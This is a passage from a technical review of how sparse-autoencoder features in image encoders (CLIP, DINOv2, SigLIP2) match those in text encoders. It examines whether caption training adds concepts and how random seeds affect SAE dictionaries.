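*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) compared DINOv2 with several language models layer by layer, without SAEs. It fitted linear maps between the models' vectors for 1,000 COCO images and their captions, then scored each map by how well its predictions correlated with the real vectors on held-out pairs. Prediction was poor between the earliest layers and improved through the middle and late ones. Early language layers could predict late DINOv2 layers, but early DINOv2 layers predicted no language layer well. This fits the CLIP result, in which depth matters much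 more for images than for text.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared nearest neighbours across 1,024 image-caption pairs. They found each image's ten nearest images in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest captions in a language model, then measured how much the two sets of pairs overlapped. On images and captions from Wikipedia, the overlap between DINOv3 (DINOv2's successor) and the language model Qwen3-8B peaked at 0.143, between layers 21 and 30. The final layers never gave the best match, and some matched far worse.

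CLIP behaves differently from models trained on images or text alone. Herbst and colleagues found that its overlap on COCO was 0.317 in the joint space, and that no other pair of layers had a higher overlap. Comparing final layers may therefore suit CLIP better than it suits those models.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took the vector for a textual concept inside Gemma 3 and searched for an image that would produce a similar vector. At layer 1, more than half of the resulting images already showed recognisable features of the animal, activity or season. This appears to contradict the findings above, but Gemma 3 receives its images through an adapter, after a separate image encoder has processed them. Its layer 1 therefore isn't comparable to layer 1 of DINOv2, which works on nearly raw patches.

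Comparing class tokens may also exaggerate the role of late layers. The survey does this, as do He and colleagues and Herbst and colleagues on the image side. In an early layer, the class token has passed through few layers that could add information from the patches, so the comparison could miss a concept that is already present in them.

### Whether joint training raises the overlap

CLIP's developers trained its two encoders to agree about which image belongs with which caption, so one might expect their features to match unusually well. At the last layer, for large models on COCO, they don't:

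| Image encoder | Trained with | To CLIP's text encoder | From CLIP's text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | captions | 0.220 | 0.255 |
| DFN | captions | 0.222 | 0.265 |
| SigLIP2 | captions | 0.274 | 0.284 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 0.254 | 0.211 |
| ViT | labels | 0.243 | 0.252 |
| MambaVision | labels | 0.219 | 0.234 |

DINOv2's features have better matches in CLIP's text encoder than the features of CLIP's image encoder do. In the other direction, CLIP's text features have better matches in CLIP's image encoder than in DINOv2, but barely better than in a ViT trained on labels. Their matches in the image encoders of DFN and SigLIP2 are better still, although CLIP's text encoder wasn't trained with either of them.

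When the target changes from BERT to CLIP's text encoder, the score of CLIP's image encoder rises by 0.017, from 0.203 to 0.220, while DINOv2's rises by 0.038, from 0.216 to 0.254. If joint training produced a special fit between CLIP's two encoders, CLIP's image encoder should gain more than DINOv2 does.

DINOv2's lead over CLIP's image encoder is fragile, however. These are their scores as sources, with CLIP's text encoder as the target:

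| Inputs and model size | CLIP image, all layers | DINOv2, all layers | CLIP image, last | DINOv2, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, large | 0.209 | 0.250 | 0.220 | 0.254 |
| COCO, base | 0.240 | 0.277 | 0.275 | 0.235 |
| Laion, large | 0.162 | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.086 |
| Flowers, large | 0.240 | 0.291 | 0.206 | 0.150 |

At the last layer, DINOv2 leads only for large models on COCO and trails in the other three settings, but across all layers it leads in all four. This fits the nearest-neighbour results, which suggest that DINOv2's most text-like features often lie before its last layer. The large gap on Laion may also arise because CLIP learned from similar web images and captions.

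The last-layer ranking is more stable when CLIP's text encoder is the source. CLIP's image encoder scores higher than DINOv2 in every setting. The label-trained ViT scores within 0.003 of CLIP's image encoder in three settings, slightly higher in two of them, and is clearly lower only on Laion (0.114 against 0.148). Training on category labels appears to bring an image encoder about as close to CLIP's text features as training on full captions does, at least on photographs of common objects and flowers.

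Averaging over all five large text encoders gives a similar result. At the last layer on COCO, the three caption-trained image encoders average 0.211 as sources, compared with 0.216 for DINOv2 and ViT. As targets, the caption-trained encoders average 0.186 and the other two average 0.155. Caption-trained image encoders thus provide somewhat better matches for text features, but their own features match text no better than those of the other image encoders. Individual features could still differ a lot between the two groups, even where the averages are similar.

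The effect of joint training is easier to see on the text side. CLIP's text features score 0.211 against DINOv2 and DFN's score 0.196, compared with 0.136 for BERT and 0.115 for DeBERTa. DINOv2 wasn't trained with any of these text encoders, so the difference can't be explained by a text encoder matching the image encoder it was trained with. CLIP and DFN also rank above BERT and DeBERTa for base models and on Flowers, though on Laion BERT scores slightly higher than CLIP. Learning from images may have changed what the CLIP and DFN text encoders represent, but the survey can't separate this from two other differences. CLIP and DFN learned from captions instead of books, and their training gave them a proper summary vector, which BERT lacks before fine-tuning.

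Several things could explain why CLIP's two encoders don't match better. Contrastive training constrains the similarities between vectors after the final linear map, and those vectors can agree even if no single image feature corresponds to a single text feature. The survey uses vectors from before that map, which the training shapes only indirectly. Noise may also contribute, since the appendix gives only one score per pair and no repeats with different SAE seeds. A difference of 0.03 is hard to interpret without knowing how much a second pair of SAEs would change it.

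The nearest-neighbour measure, which doesn't depend on SAEs, also shows that encoders can agree strongly without joint training. Herbst and colleagues paired DINOv2 and DINOv3 with two large text-embedding models and found overlaps above 0.3 on COCO and on DOCCI, a set of images with long, detailed captions. These pairs outscored CLIP and SigLIP2, but their text models are far larger than CLIP's, so the result doesn't show that joint training is useless. A newer jointly trained model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, scored higher than any of the separately trained pairs, with 0.407 on COCO and 0.445 on DOCCI.

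### The odd case of SigLIP2's text encoder

SigLIP2's text encoder stands out in every cross-modal table. For large models on COCO, with all layers included, it scores between 0.037 and 0.051 as a source against the five image encoders, and between 0.128 and 0.171 as a target for them. The source score stays at or below 0.101 for the base model and on the other two datasets, so the result isn't specific to one set of SAEs.

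Cornet and colleagues take this to suggest that SigLIP2 encodes many concepts that image encoders lack. Its scores against other text encoders show that these features aren't noise. The all-layer score from SigLIP2's text encoder to BERT on COCO is 0.578, the highest for any two of the ten large encoders.

A few heavily weighted features could produce the same pattern. Suppose 5% of SigLIP2's text features account for 80% of its total activation and respond to something that an image doesn't determine, such as the caption's length or punctuation. Let their best correlations with an image encoder be 0.02, close to chance, and let the other 95% average 0.20. Then

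$$\text{wMPPC} = 0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.056$$

$$\text{MPPC} = 0.05 \times 0.02 + 0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.191$$

If the same heavy features matched BERT at 0.65 and the rest matched it at 0.30, the weighted score against BERT would be 0.58. So a small group of features could make SigLIP2's text encoder look almost unrelated to images and very close to BERT, even if most of its features were ordinary. This explanation is untested, but computing the unweighted score or leaving out the most active 1% of features would test it.

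Weighting can't fully explain the low scores of SigLIP2's text encoder, however. Only the source's weights enter the score, so when this encoder is the target, its activations don't affect the weighting, yet it still has the lowest scores of any text encoder. At the last layer on COCO, the five image encoders average 0.136 against it, compared with 0.216 to 0.245 against the other four text encoders. Its features seem to match images less well, but the gap is much smaller than the source scores suggest.

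*SPARC* (2025), a study that reconstructs one encoder's activations from another's sparse code, gives some independent support. It tests five text encoders, including one from the SigLIP family. When all the encoders had to use the same active features, codes from the other four explained only 57% to 60% of the variance in SigLIP's activations, compared with at least 64% for each of the other encoders. SigLIP's code was also the least useful for reconstructing the others. This test doesn't weight features by total activation, so SigLIP's text encoder seems to be unusual even without that weighting.

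The reason may be how the model summarises a caption. *SigLIP 2* describes a pooling step that uses attention to combine the vectors of all tokens after the last layer. If no single token is trained to represent the whole caption, one token's vector from inside the network may be a poor summary. The encoder also has a multilingual vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and was trained partly on non-English text, which could give it features that rarely activate on English COCO captions.

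### What changes with the input data

Cross-modal overlap at the last layer is lower on Laion and Flowers than on COCO. From image to text, the average falls from 0.213 on COCO to 0.119 on Laion and 0.133 on Flowers. From text to image, it falls from 0.173 on COCO to 0.122 on Laion but only to 0.166 on Flowers.

Cornet and colleagues attribute the lower scores to captions that fit their images less well. People wrote COCO's captions while looking at each image, whereas Laion's come from web pages and may describe a product, a news story or nothing visible in the image. Cornet and colleagues propose that wMPPC could also be used to judge the quality of image-text datasets and to select training data.

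Experiments that hold the images fixed show that captions do affect such measures. Comparing captions of the same COCO images, He and colleagues found that those with a higher CLIP score (CLIP's own rating of how well a caption fits an image) aligned better with DINOv2. Averaging the vectors of several captions per image improved alignment further, up to about ten captions. Herbst and colleagues used a language model to shorten DOCCI's captions in steps to a tenth of their length, and the overlap fell as the captions lost detail.

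Whether captions explain the survey's differences is another matter. Splitting the last-layer scores by text encoder helps here. Each number averages over the five large image encoders as sources:

| Text encoder as target | COCO | Laion | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.243 | 0.127 | 0.198 |
| DFN | 0.245 | 0.144 | 0.212 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.136 | 0.060 | 0.068 |
| BERT | 0.216 | 0.142 | 0.093 |
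| DeBERTa | 0.223 | 0.124 | 0.095 |

On Laion, all five text encoders lose from a third to more than half of their score, as one would expect if poor captions caused the drop. On Flowers, CLIP and DFN lose less than a fifth, while BERT and DeBERTa lose more than half. Poor captions should hurt every text encoder, so the Flowers result looks more like a difference in what the encoders learned. CLIP and DFN learned from captioned images and may represent flower names by how the flowers look, while BERT learned the names only from text.

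The datasets also differ in ways that have nothing to do with captions:

- **Size.** Flowers is so small that chance makes up a noticeable part of its scores. The SAEs also have less to learn from. A large encoder's dictionary has 8,192 features, three more than the number of images in Flowers.
- **Variety of subjects.** Nilsback and Zisserman (2024), in *Oxford 102 Category Flower Dataset*, list 102 kinds of flower with 40 to 258 images each. Features that separate kitchens from giraffes have nothing to separate in such a set, and only finer distinctions can produce a correlation. The last-layer image-to-image average is higher on Flowers (0.377) than on COCO (0.265), which Cornet and colleagues attribute to this lack of variety.
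- **Retrained SAEs.** Each dataset has its own dictionaries. An SAE trained on flowers may devote its features to petals and colours, so the survey doesn't measure the same features on three sets of data. It measures three sets of features.

Shuffling some of COCO's captions among its images would show how strongly wMPPC responds to caption quality alone. Cutting COCO to the size of Flowers would isolate the effect of dataset size, and running the COCO dictionaries on Laion would separate the effect of new inputs from that of new features. Until someone runs these tests, a low wMPPC is weak grounds for rejecting a dataset.

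### Model size and the survey's limits

Base models score slightly higher than large ones. On COCO, with all layers included, the image-to-image average is 0.509 for base models and 0.463 for large ones, and the image-to-text averages are 0.225 and 0.204, respectively. At the last layer, the cross-modal averages differ by less than 0.01. Cornet and colleagues conclude that model size doesn't alter their findings.

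This does not support the idea that encoders converge as they grow, but the test is narrow. The image encoders differ in size by a factor of about 3.5, and some differ in other ways too. For example, the base CLIP encoder cuts images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, while the large one uses patches of 14 by 14.

Herbst and colleagues studied a wider range of language models, 21 in total, and looked at ability instead of size. On DOCCI, models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, aligned better with DINOv3 (correlation 0.66). The correlation was only 0.26 on a dataset with short synthetic captions, so this kind of trend could be hard to see when captions are less informative.

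Cornet and colleagues name several limits of their work. The survey covers only transformer-based encoders, because networks with large, hierarchical feature maps would need either enormous SAEs or SAEs of different sizes at different layers. It also leaves out models that generate text or images. wMPPC is asymmetric, so it can't serve as a distance between models. Finally, an SAE may not extract every concept that an encoder uses, so the score could omit concepts that two encoders share.

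## What training with text changes in an image encoder

Average scores barely differ between caption-trained and vision-only image encoders, so Cornet and colleagues also examined the features of CLIP's image encoder one at a time.

### Features that caption-trained encoders share

Using COCO as input, the researchers ranked the 8,192 features from the last layer of the large CLIP image encoder by Comparative Sharedness. A feature scores high if it is very active and its weakest match in one group of models is still better than its strongest match in another.

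The group that should share the feature contains the image encoders of DFN and SigLIP2, plus a second SAE trained on the same CLIP encoder with a different seed. The group that should lack it contains DINOv2, MambaVision and the ViT. Cornet and colleagues chose CLIP as the source partly because it is the oldest and weakest of the three VLMs, so if it has a feature that vision-only encoders lack, better performance is unlikely to be the reason.

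The paper doesn't explain why it includes the second CLIP SAE, but the formula suggests that the purpose is to filter out features that depend on the seed. The score uses the weakest match in the group, so a feature that only one of the two SAEs happened to learn can't rank high.

Cornet and colleagues inspected the top 1% of the ranking, 81 features, and described seven types:

| Type | Images that activate the features |
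|---|---|
| Children's ages | Children at birthday parties, brushing their teeth or playing baseball, with a particular age range for each feature |
| Pets behaving oddly | Cats and dogs wearing ties or hats, or sitting on laptops |
| Rooms | A bathroom, for example, whether the picture shows the sink, the toilet or the bath |
| Vehicle classes | High-speed, freight and steam trains together, with similar features for planes, cars, buses and boats |
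| Old photographs | Grey, blurry pictures that look old |
| Regions | Elephants, zebras and giraffes, or pasta, lasagne and pizza |
| Things one rides | Horses, skis, snowboards, bicycles, surfboards and jet skis |

CLIP has features for zebras alone and for pizzas alone, but neither kind scored well. Zebras look alike, so an encoder can group them by their stripes without any text, and CLIP's zebra feature has a good match in the vision-only encoders. Elephants, zebras and giraffes look very different, but they come from the same continent, which a caption on the web might mention.

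A worked example shows how the score separates the two cases. Suppose each of the three animals appears in 2% of images, never together, and DINOv2 has one feature per animal. If features simply switch on and off, a CLIP feature for all three animals correlates with DINOv2's zebra feature at

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.94}{0.06 \times 0.98}} \approx 0.57$$

If the feature's weakest match among the VLMs is 0.75, its score per unit of activation is 0.75² − 0.57², or about 0.24. A zebra feature that matches every encoder at 0.75 scores zero.

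In this example, DINOv2 still represents all three animals, and adding up its three features would reproduce CLIP's feature exactly. A high score therefore means that no single feature of a vision-only encoder matches well, but the encoder may still represent the concept with several features. The same could be true of trains, bathrooms and things people ride.

Cornet and colleagues also identified the seven types by inspection, looking at the images that activate each feature most strongly. They don't report how many of the 81 features belong to each type, and they knew that the features came from the top of the ranking. In a stricter test, people would label the 81 features mixed with randomly chosen ones, without knowing which were which. The list also depends on COCO, since the SAEs learned from its many pictures of pets in odd situations.

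### Whether text encoders have the same features

If these features come from text, encoders trained only on text might have counterparts for them. Cornet and colleagues therefore ranked the same CLIP features again, using BERT and DeBERTa as the group that should share a feature and keeping the same group that should lack it.

A feature scores above zero in this text ranking only if both networks that received the captions match it better than any of the three networks that received the images. This condition is demanding because CLIP's last-layer image features match the text networks less well on average, at 0.203 for BERT and 0.207 for DeBERTa, compared with 0.208 for DINOv2, 0.215 for MambaVision and 0.232 for the ViT.

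The top 81 features in the text ranking included children in specific situations, rooms, vehicles, oddly behaving pets and old photographs. Sixteen features were in the top 81 of both rankings. Cornet and colleagues say the similarity supports the hypothesis that text pretraining produced these features.

Two independent rankings would share about 81 × 81 / 8,192 features, or 0.8, so 16 looks like strong evidence. But the rankings are not independent. With $S_i$ as the feature's total activation and $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ as its best match in the vision-only group, the two scores are

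$$\Delta_i^{\text{VLM}} = S_i\left(\rho_{\text{VLM}}^2 - \rho_{\text{vis}}^2\right), \qquad \Delta_i^{\text{text}} = S_i\left(\rho_{\text{text}}^2 - \rho_{\text{vis}}^2\right)$$

The two rankings differ in only one of their three quantities, so a very active feature with poor matches in the vision-only encoders has an advantage in both, regardless of how well it matches text.

Suppose the two shared quantities, activity and poor vision-only matches, restrict both top lists to the same *n* candidates, and the lists are otherwise unrelated. The expected overlap is then 81² / *n*, or 16 when *n* is about 410 (5% of the dictionary). If the field is that narrow, the overlap is not evidence about the effect of text. Feature weights vary widely, so some narrowing is certain, but the paper doesn't report how much. A simple check would be to shuffle the text correlations among features with similar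 values of $S_i$ and $\rho_{\text{vis}}$, rank them again and count how many still appear in both lists.

A match with BERT shows that people mention the concept when they describe an image, but the image encoder may have learned the concept without text. An encoder could learn to recognise kitchens from pictures alone, and its kitchen feature would still correlate with a text feature for the word "kitchen". Crediting the feature to training with text therefore requires that vision-only encoders lack a good match, and that text is the only explanation for this difference.

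The riding feature needs particular caution. Cornet and colleagues suggest that it relies solely on textual information, because horses and jet skis look different but share an English verb. However, they don't list riding among the types in the text ranking, where a verb-based feature should rank high. The images could also share something visible, such as a person balanced on a moving object outdoors. Regions are also missing from that list, perhaps because a COCO caption is more likely to name a giraffe than a continent.

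### Countries and accidents in CLIP and DINOv2

Cornet and colleagues see their regional features as confirming an earlier comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 by Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. Stevens, Chao and colleagues trained one SAE per model, each with 24,576 features, on the vectors of individual patches of ImageNet photographs at layer 11 of a 12-layer encoder. They used a penalty on feature values instead of TopK.

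To find a feature, a person selects some patches in an image. The software encodes each patch, adds up the codes and picks the features with the highest totals. It then shows the ImageNet images that activate those features most, and the person judges what they have in common.

Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement tiles of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. Another responds to the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols but not to the Belgian flag. A third responds to a portrait of George Washington but not to one of Louis XIV. They also found an accident feature that responds to photographs of car and plane crashes and to cartoon crashes.

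Stevens and colleagues then looked for counterparts to these CLIP features in DINOv2. The closest match to the Brazil feature responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. The closest match to the accident feature missed some of the examples, and its top images did not show crashes. Stevens and colleagues conclude that captions give CLIP cultural knowledge and abstract concepts that purely visual training does not provide.

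The examples are striking but few, and the study doesn't count how many CLIP features lack a counterpart. The search also ran only from CLIP to DINOv2. Searching CLIP for DINOv2's features might turn up just as many without a match. A poor nearest match can again mean that a concept is divided among several features. Stevens and colleagues report that DINOv2 splits the accident pictures among several features, such as one for crumpled metal.

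Their paper also reports interventions, which provide stronger evidence about what a feature does inside one model. For instance, suppressing a CLIP feature for blue feathers changed a classifier's answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. The interventions they describe concern features such as feathers, sand and beds, so the evidence for cultural differences between CLIP and DINOv2 comes from inspection alone.

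### Captions are only one of the differences

If DINOv2 does lack these features, the reason could be its training images or objective rather than the absence of captions, because the two encoders differ in all three. An encoder may need to process many images of birthday parties or cats in ties before it forms a feature for them, and an uncurated web collection may contain more of these images. The objective could matter for old photographs, because DINO-type training teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of one image. If the alterations change colour and sharpness, the network learns to ignore the properties that make a photograph look old.

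The same problem affects the groups that Cornet and colleagues compared. Their three VLMs learned from large web collections, while the other three encoders learned from smaller, curated sets, two of them with category labels as well. Labels therefore did not produce the high-ranking features, but captions, web images or scale might have.

CLIP and DFN differ mainly in their training images, so if architecture and objective largely determined the features, CLIP should match DFN especially well. These are the last-layer scores on COCO, with two label-trained encoders as a reference:

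| Source | To DFN | To SigLIP2 | To DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.265 | 0.278 | 0.208 |
| MambaVision | 0.258 | 0.281 | 0.214 |
| ViT | 0.272 | 0.286 | 0.226 |

CLIP's features match DFN's no better than they match SigLIP2's, although SigLIP2 differs from CLIP in more ways. They match the features of both these caption-trained encoders better than they match DINOv2's. MambaVision and the ViT, which were trained on labels rather than captions, show almost the same pattern. DINOv2's last layer seems to be a poor target for every source encoder, so its low score here is weak evidence about the effect of captions.

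When all layers are included, the difference between DFN and DINOv2 almost disappears, with CLIP scoring 0.489 against DFN and 0.486 against DINOv2. Anything that caption training adds must therefore be in the late layers or in too few features to change the average noticeably. These scores don't show how much of the difference between CLIP and DFN comes from their training data, because the survey doesn't include a second CLIP trained on the same images from a different random initialization.

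### Training on the same images with and without captions

A cleaner test is to train two encoders on the same images and give captions to only one of them. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Both encoders had the same base-sized transformer architecture and were trained for 20 epochs on the same 10 million web images.

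The two encoders were about equally good at general classification. With a linear classifier on top, CLIP reached 65.8% on ImageNet and DINO reached 66.4%. CLIP was far better at distinguishing car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%). Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help an encoder separate similar categories, although DINO did slightly better on flowers (80.7% against CLIP's 78.7%).

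They then looked for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. In the examples they show, CLIP grouped images by object type or visible text, even across different styles, while DINO grouped them by colour and style. This agrees with the vehicle features in Cornet and colleagues' ranking and the accident feature in Stevens and colleagues' work. Different training images can't explain the difference between the encoders.

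Two small measurements partly support this description. For pictures that each contained a different letter or digit, the average similarity was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, so CLIP separated the characters much more clearly. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, the values were 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP. DINO separated the patterns slightly better, as expected, but the difference is too small to show much about its sensitivity to visual structure.

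Liu and colleagues also connected each encoder to a language model, following the design of LLaVA. With CLIP, the system correctly answered 47.5% of questions about text in images, compared with 40.0% with DINO. The two versions scored nearly the same on other kinds of questions. With a newer language model, the CLIP version also led by almost four percentage points on general questions, so part of the benefit depends on the system that uses the features.

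This experiment holds the images, architecture and amount of training fixed, but the training objective still differs because DINO has no captions to match. It also uses only 10 million images, and any advantage from captions at that scale could shrink when an image-only encoder trains on far more images.

*Language guidance* can take forms other than captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compares the accuracy of image classifiers trained with and without help from a language model. One form of guidance raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 58.73% to 65.63%. Another raised it only to 60.02% and lowered accuracy on the simpler CIFAR-10 from 94.84% to 93.41%. So the effect of text depends on how it is used in training, but we can't tell from accuracy alone which concepts changed.

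Results from newer image-only encoders also cast doubt on whether this kind of knowledge requires captions. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested whether encoders place written words with related meanings near each other. They printed each word on 96 photographs and made control images with a scrambled texture in place of the letters. They then subtracted the encoder's vector for each control image from its vector for the matching image with the word. They averaged these differences for each word, then subtracted the average over all words to get one direction per word.

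They used these directions to test whether a country's capital was among its ten nearest neighbours out of 1,560 other real and invented words. They also used the directions to compare printed class names with photographs, checking whether the correct class was among the ten nearest of 1,000.

| Encoder | Training | Capital found | Class found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size | Images and captions | 55% | 85.5% |
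| DINOv3-H | Images alone | 60% | 64.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | Images alone | 60% | 32.5% |
| DINOv2, three sizes | Images alone | 0–1.7% | 0–1% |
| Web-DINO-1B | Images alone | 0% | 2% |
| Chance | | 0.6% | 1% |

The two large DINOv3 encoders, trained without captions or labels, link countries to capitals about as often as CLIP does, while DINOv2 performs at about chance. Comparing CLIP only with DINOv2 would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about image-only training in general. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the largest DINOv2 and Web-DINO-1B each have at least a billion parameters and fail both tests.

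Gjølbye and colleagues can't say where the knowledge comes from. DINOv3's training images come mainly from public Instagram posts, where words often appear inside the picture, beside the things they name or next to other words. An encoder trained without captions may therefore still have learned from text. The test concerns printed words, so it doesn't show that DINOv3 has a feature for Brazilian scenery or African animals.

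These results suggest two experiments with SAE features. One is to repeat Cornet and colleagues' ranking with DINOv3 added to the encoders that should lack a feature. Features that still ranked near the top would be stronger candidates for an effect of captions. The other is to train SAEs on a matched pair of encoders, such as Liu and colleagues' CLIP and DINO. No published study appears to use SAEs to compare encoders trained on the same images with and without text, so the claim that captions cause these features still lacks a controlled test.

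### Changing an encoder after pretraining

Another way to isolate the effect of text is to take an encoder trained only on images and then train it further with text. Gjølbye and colleagues did this with ten encoders, using contrastive training on COCO images and captions. They left out images with visible text so that the encoders could not simply learn to recognize written words.

Training with COCO captions changed DINOv3-H but barely changed the other nine encoders. With four printed images per word, DINOv3-H placed a word's synonym among its ten nearest neighbours 11% of the time after training, up from about 2%. It also grouped nouns by category more clearly, but it became worse at finding capitals. The captions may have made existing knowledge in DINOv3-H easier to recover, although Gjølbye and colleagues can't rule out that the encoder learned new relations. The result is weaker evidence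 about pretraining with captions, since COCO is tiny compared with CLIP's 400 million pairs.

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used SAE features to compare a CLIP image encoder before and after adaptation. They trained an SAE with 49,152 features on the second-to-last layer of a base-sized encoder, then adapted CLIP to 11 classification tasks with MaPLe, a method that adds a few trainable tokens to the early layers of both CLIP encoders and leaves the weights unchanged. Because the weights don't change, they could apply the same SAE to both versions and didn't have to match features between two SAEs.

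For each class, they counted the features that were highly active in both versions, only before adaptation or only after it. These are the averages for the classes that MaPLe trained on, in four of the tasks:

| Task | Accuracy before and after | Active in both | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.9% → 73.8% | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Flowers | 56.3% → 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
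| Textures | 53.1% → 75.2% | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images of land use) | 42.6% → 73.1% | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 |

On flowers, accuracy rose by almost 32 percentage points while the active features stayed practically the same. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly changes how existing features map to classes. EuroSAT is the main exception, perhaps because satellite images are so unlike ordinary photographs.

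Accuracy and features can change separately. CLIP's accuracy on flowers improved greatly while its active features stayed almost the same, and Liu and colleagues' two encoders grouped images differently despite nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. So better performance on a task is not evidence that a VLM has additional visual concepts.

However, MaPLe learns from a few labelled examples per class instead of captions, and its frozen weights leave the encoder little capacity to form new features. An SAE trained on the original CLIP also has no feature for a concept that emerges only later, so the concept would appear as reconstruction error or a mixture of old features. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and could have larger effects, but Lim and colleagues leave it to future work.

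## Checks against random seeds, untrained networks and model size

Much of the evidence about captions comes from missing matches. A CLIP feature counts as a likely product of text if no DINOv2 feature resembles it. But DINOv2 could represent the concept even if its SAE fails to learn a feature for it, since even two SAEs trained on the same encoder don't learn all the same features. Matches can also be misleading. Features of two untrained networks may match simply because the inputs are related, and a larger network may score higher only because it has more features to choose from.

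### Two dictionaries for one network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Paulo and Belrose compared the SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other so that the average similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They ran the matching once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each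 time. Only 42% of the features were shared. In a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the share was 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 features.

Dropping the one-to-one rule and taking each feature's nearest neighbour in the other SAE, as MPPC does with correlations, barely changed the shared fraction. This is reassuring for two SAEs of the same network, but less so for an image encoder and a text encoder, whose features may differ in how specific they are.

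Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, for nine in all, and found that about 35% of a dictionary's features were missing from all of the other eight. If each of those eight had an independent 42% chance of containing a given feature, only about 1% would be missing from all of them (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). So some features turn up in nearly every run and others in hardly any.

Some unmatched features are meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature is active, yet the feature's cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only about 0.10. Shared features were easier to explain on average, but a single SAE evidently misses many meaningful features.

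Overlap also depended on the training settings. It fell as the dictionary or *k* grew, and it rose with longer training. TopK SAEs were less reproducible than SAEs with a penalty on feature values, even at the same sparsity. This is a concern for the survey of 21 encoders, which used TopK SAEs. Its smaller dictionaries should help, but two SAEs on the same CLIP image encoder still scored well below 1.

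### When a missing match means a missing concept

Cornet and colleagues used a second SAE for CLIP to guard against seed effects in their search for caption-related features, but they used only one each for DINOv2, MambaVision and the ViT. A concept could therefore look absent from those three models because their SAEs happened to miss it.

In Pythia, 58% of features were unmatched. If each of the three SAEs had the same chance of missing a concept that its encoder represents, and the misses were independent, all three would miss the concept about 20% of the time (0.58³). The figure would be higher if some concepts are generally hard for SAEs to learn, as the nine-seed experiment suggests. This is only an illustration, because the 58% comes from a strict test of directions in a language model. A feature that fails that test may still have a moderately high correlation with a feature in the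 other dictionary.

An easy remedy would be to train several SAEs per vision-only encoder and add them all to the group that should lack a feature. A CLIP feature would then rank high only if none of those SAEs had a good match for it. This would not help with concepts that an encoder's SAEs consistently miss.

### Making dictionaries more stable

Another option is to change how SAEs learn. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that small changes to a vision dataset can substantially alter the dictionary an ordinary SAE learns. Older dictionary-learning methods were more stable but reconstructed the data less accurately. The comparison covered five methods on four models, each at five levels of sparsity.

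An ordinary SAE can place a feature's direction anywhere in activation space. An archetypal SAE builds each direction $D_i$ as a weighted average of real activation vectors $a_j$:

$$D_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

This keeps every direction inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains all the activation vectors, so an SAE can't use directions far from anything the encoder produces. *Archetypal SAE* presents this as a way to reduce instability, and the constraint works with TopK and other SAE types.

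The cause of the improvement is disputed. Li (2026) reports in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* that Brzozowski and Chung later attributed the stability of archetypal SAEs to how they are initialised and to the metric used to score stability. Li also cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that groups of directions recur across seeds where single features do not. If so, a score that matches features one at a time may understate how much two dictionaries share.

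Stability is also not the same as completeness. A method that returned the same dictionary every time could miss the same concepts every time.

### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can have similar directions but activate on different parts of an image. Li therefore tested whether removing a feature changes an encoder in the same way as removing its match from another seed's SAE. The test removes a feature's contribution from every patch at one layer, runs the later layers and records the change *δ* in the encoder's output. It then does the same for the matched feature, which gives a second change *δ′*. The error, summed over images, is

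$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE and compared them with their matches in the other four SAEs from the same setting.

| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
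|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP image encoder, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

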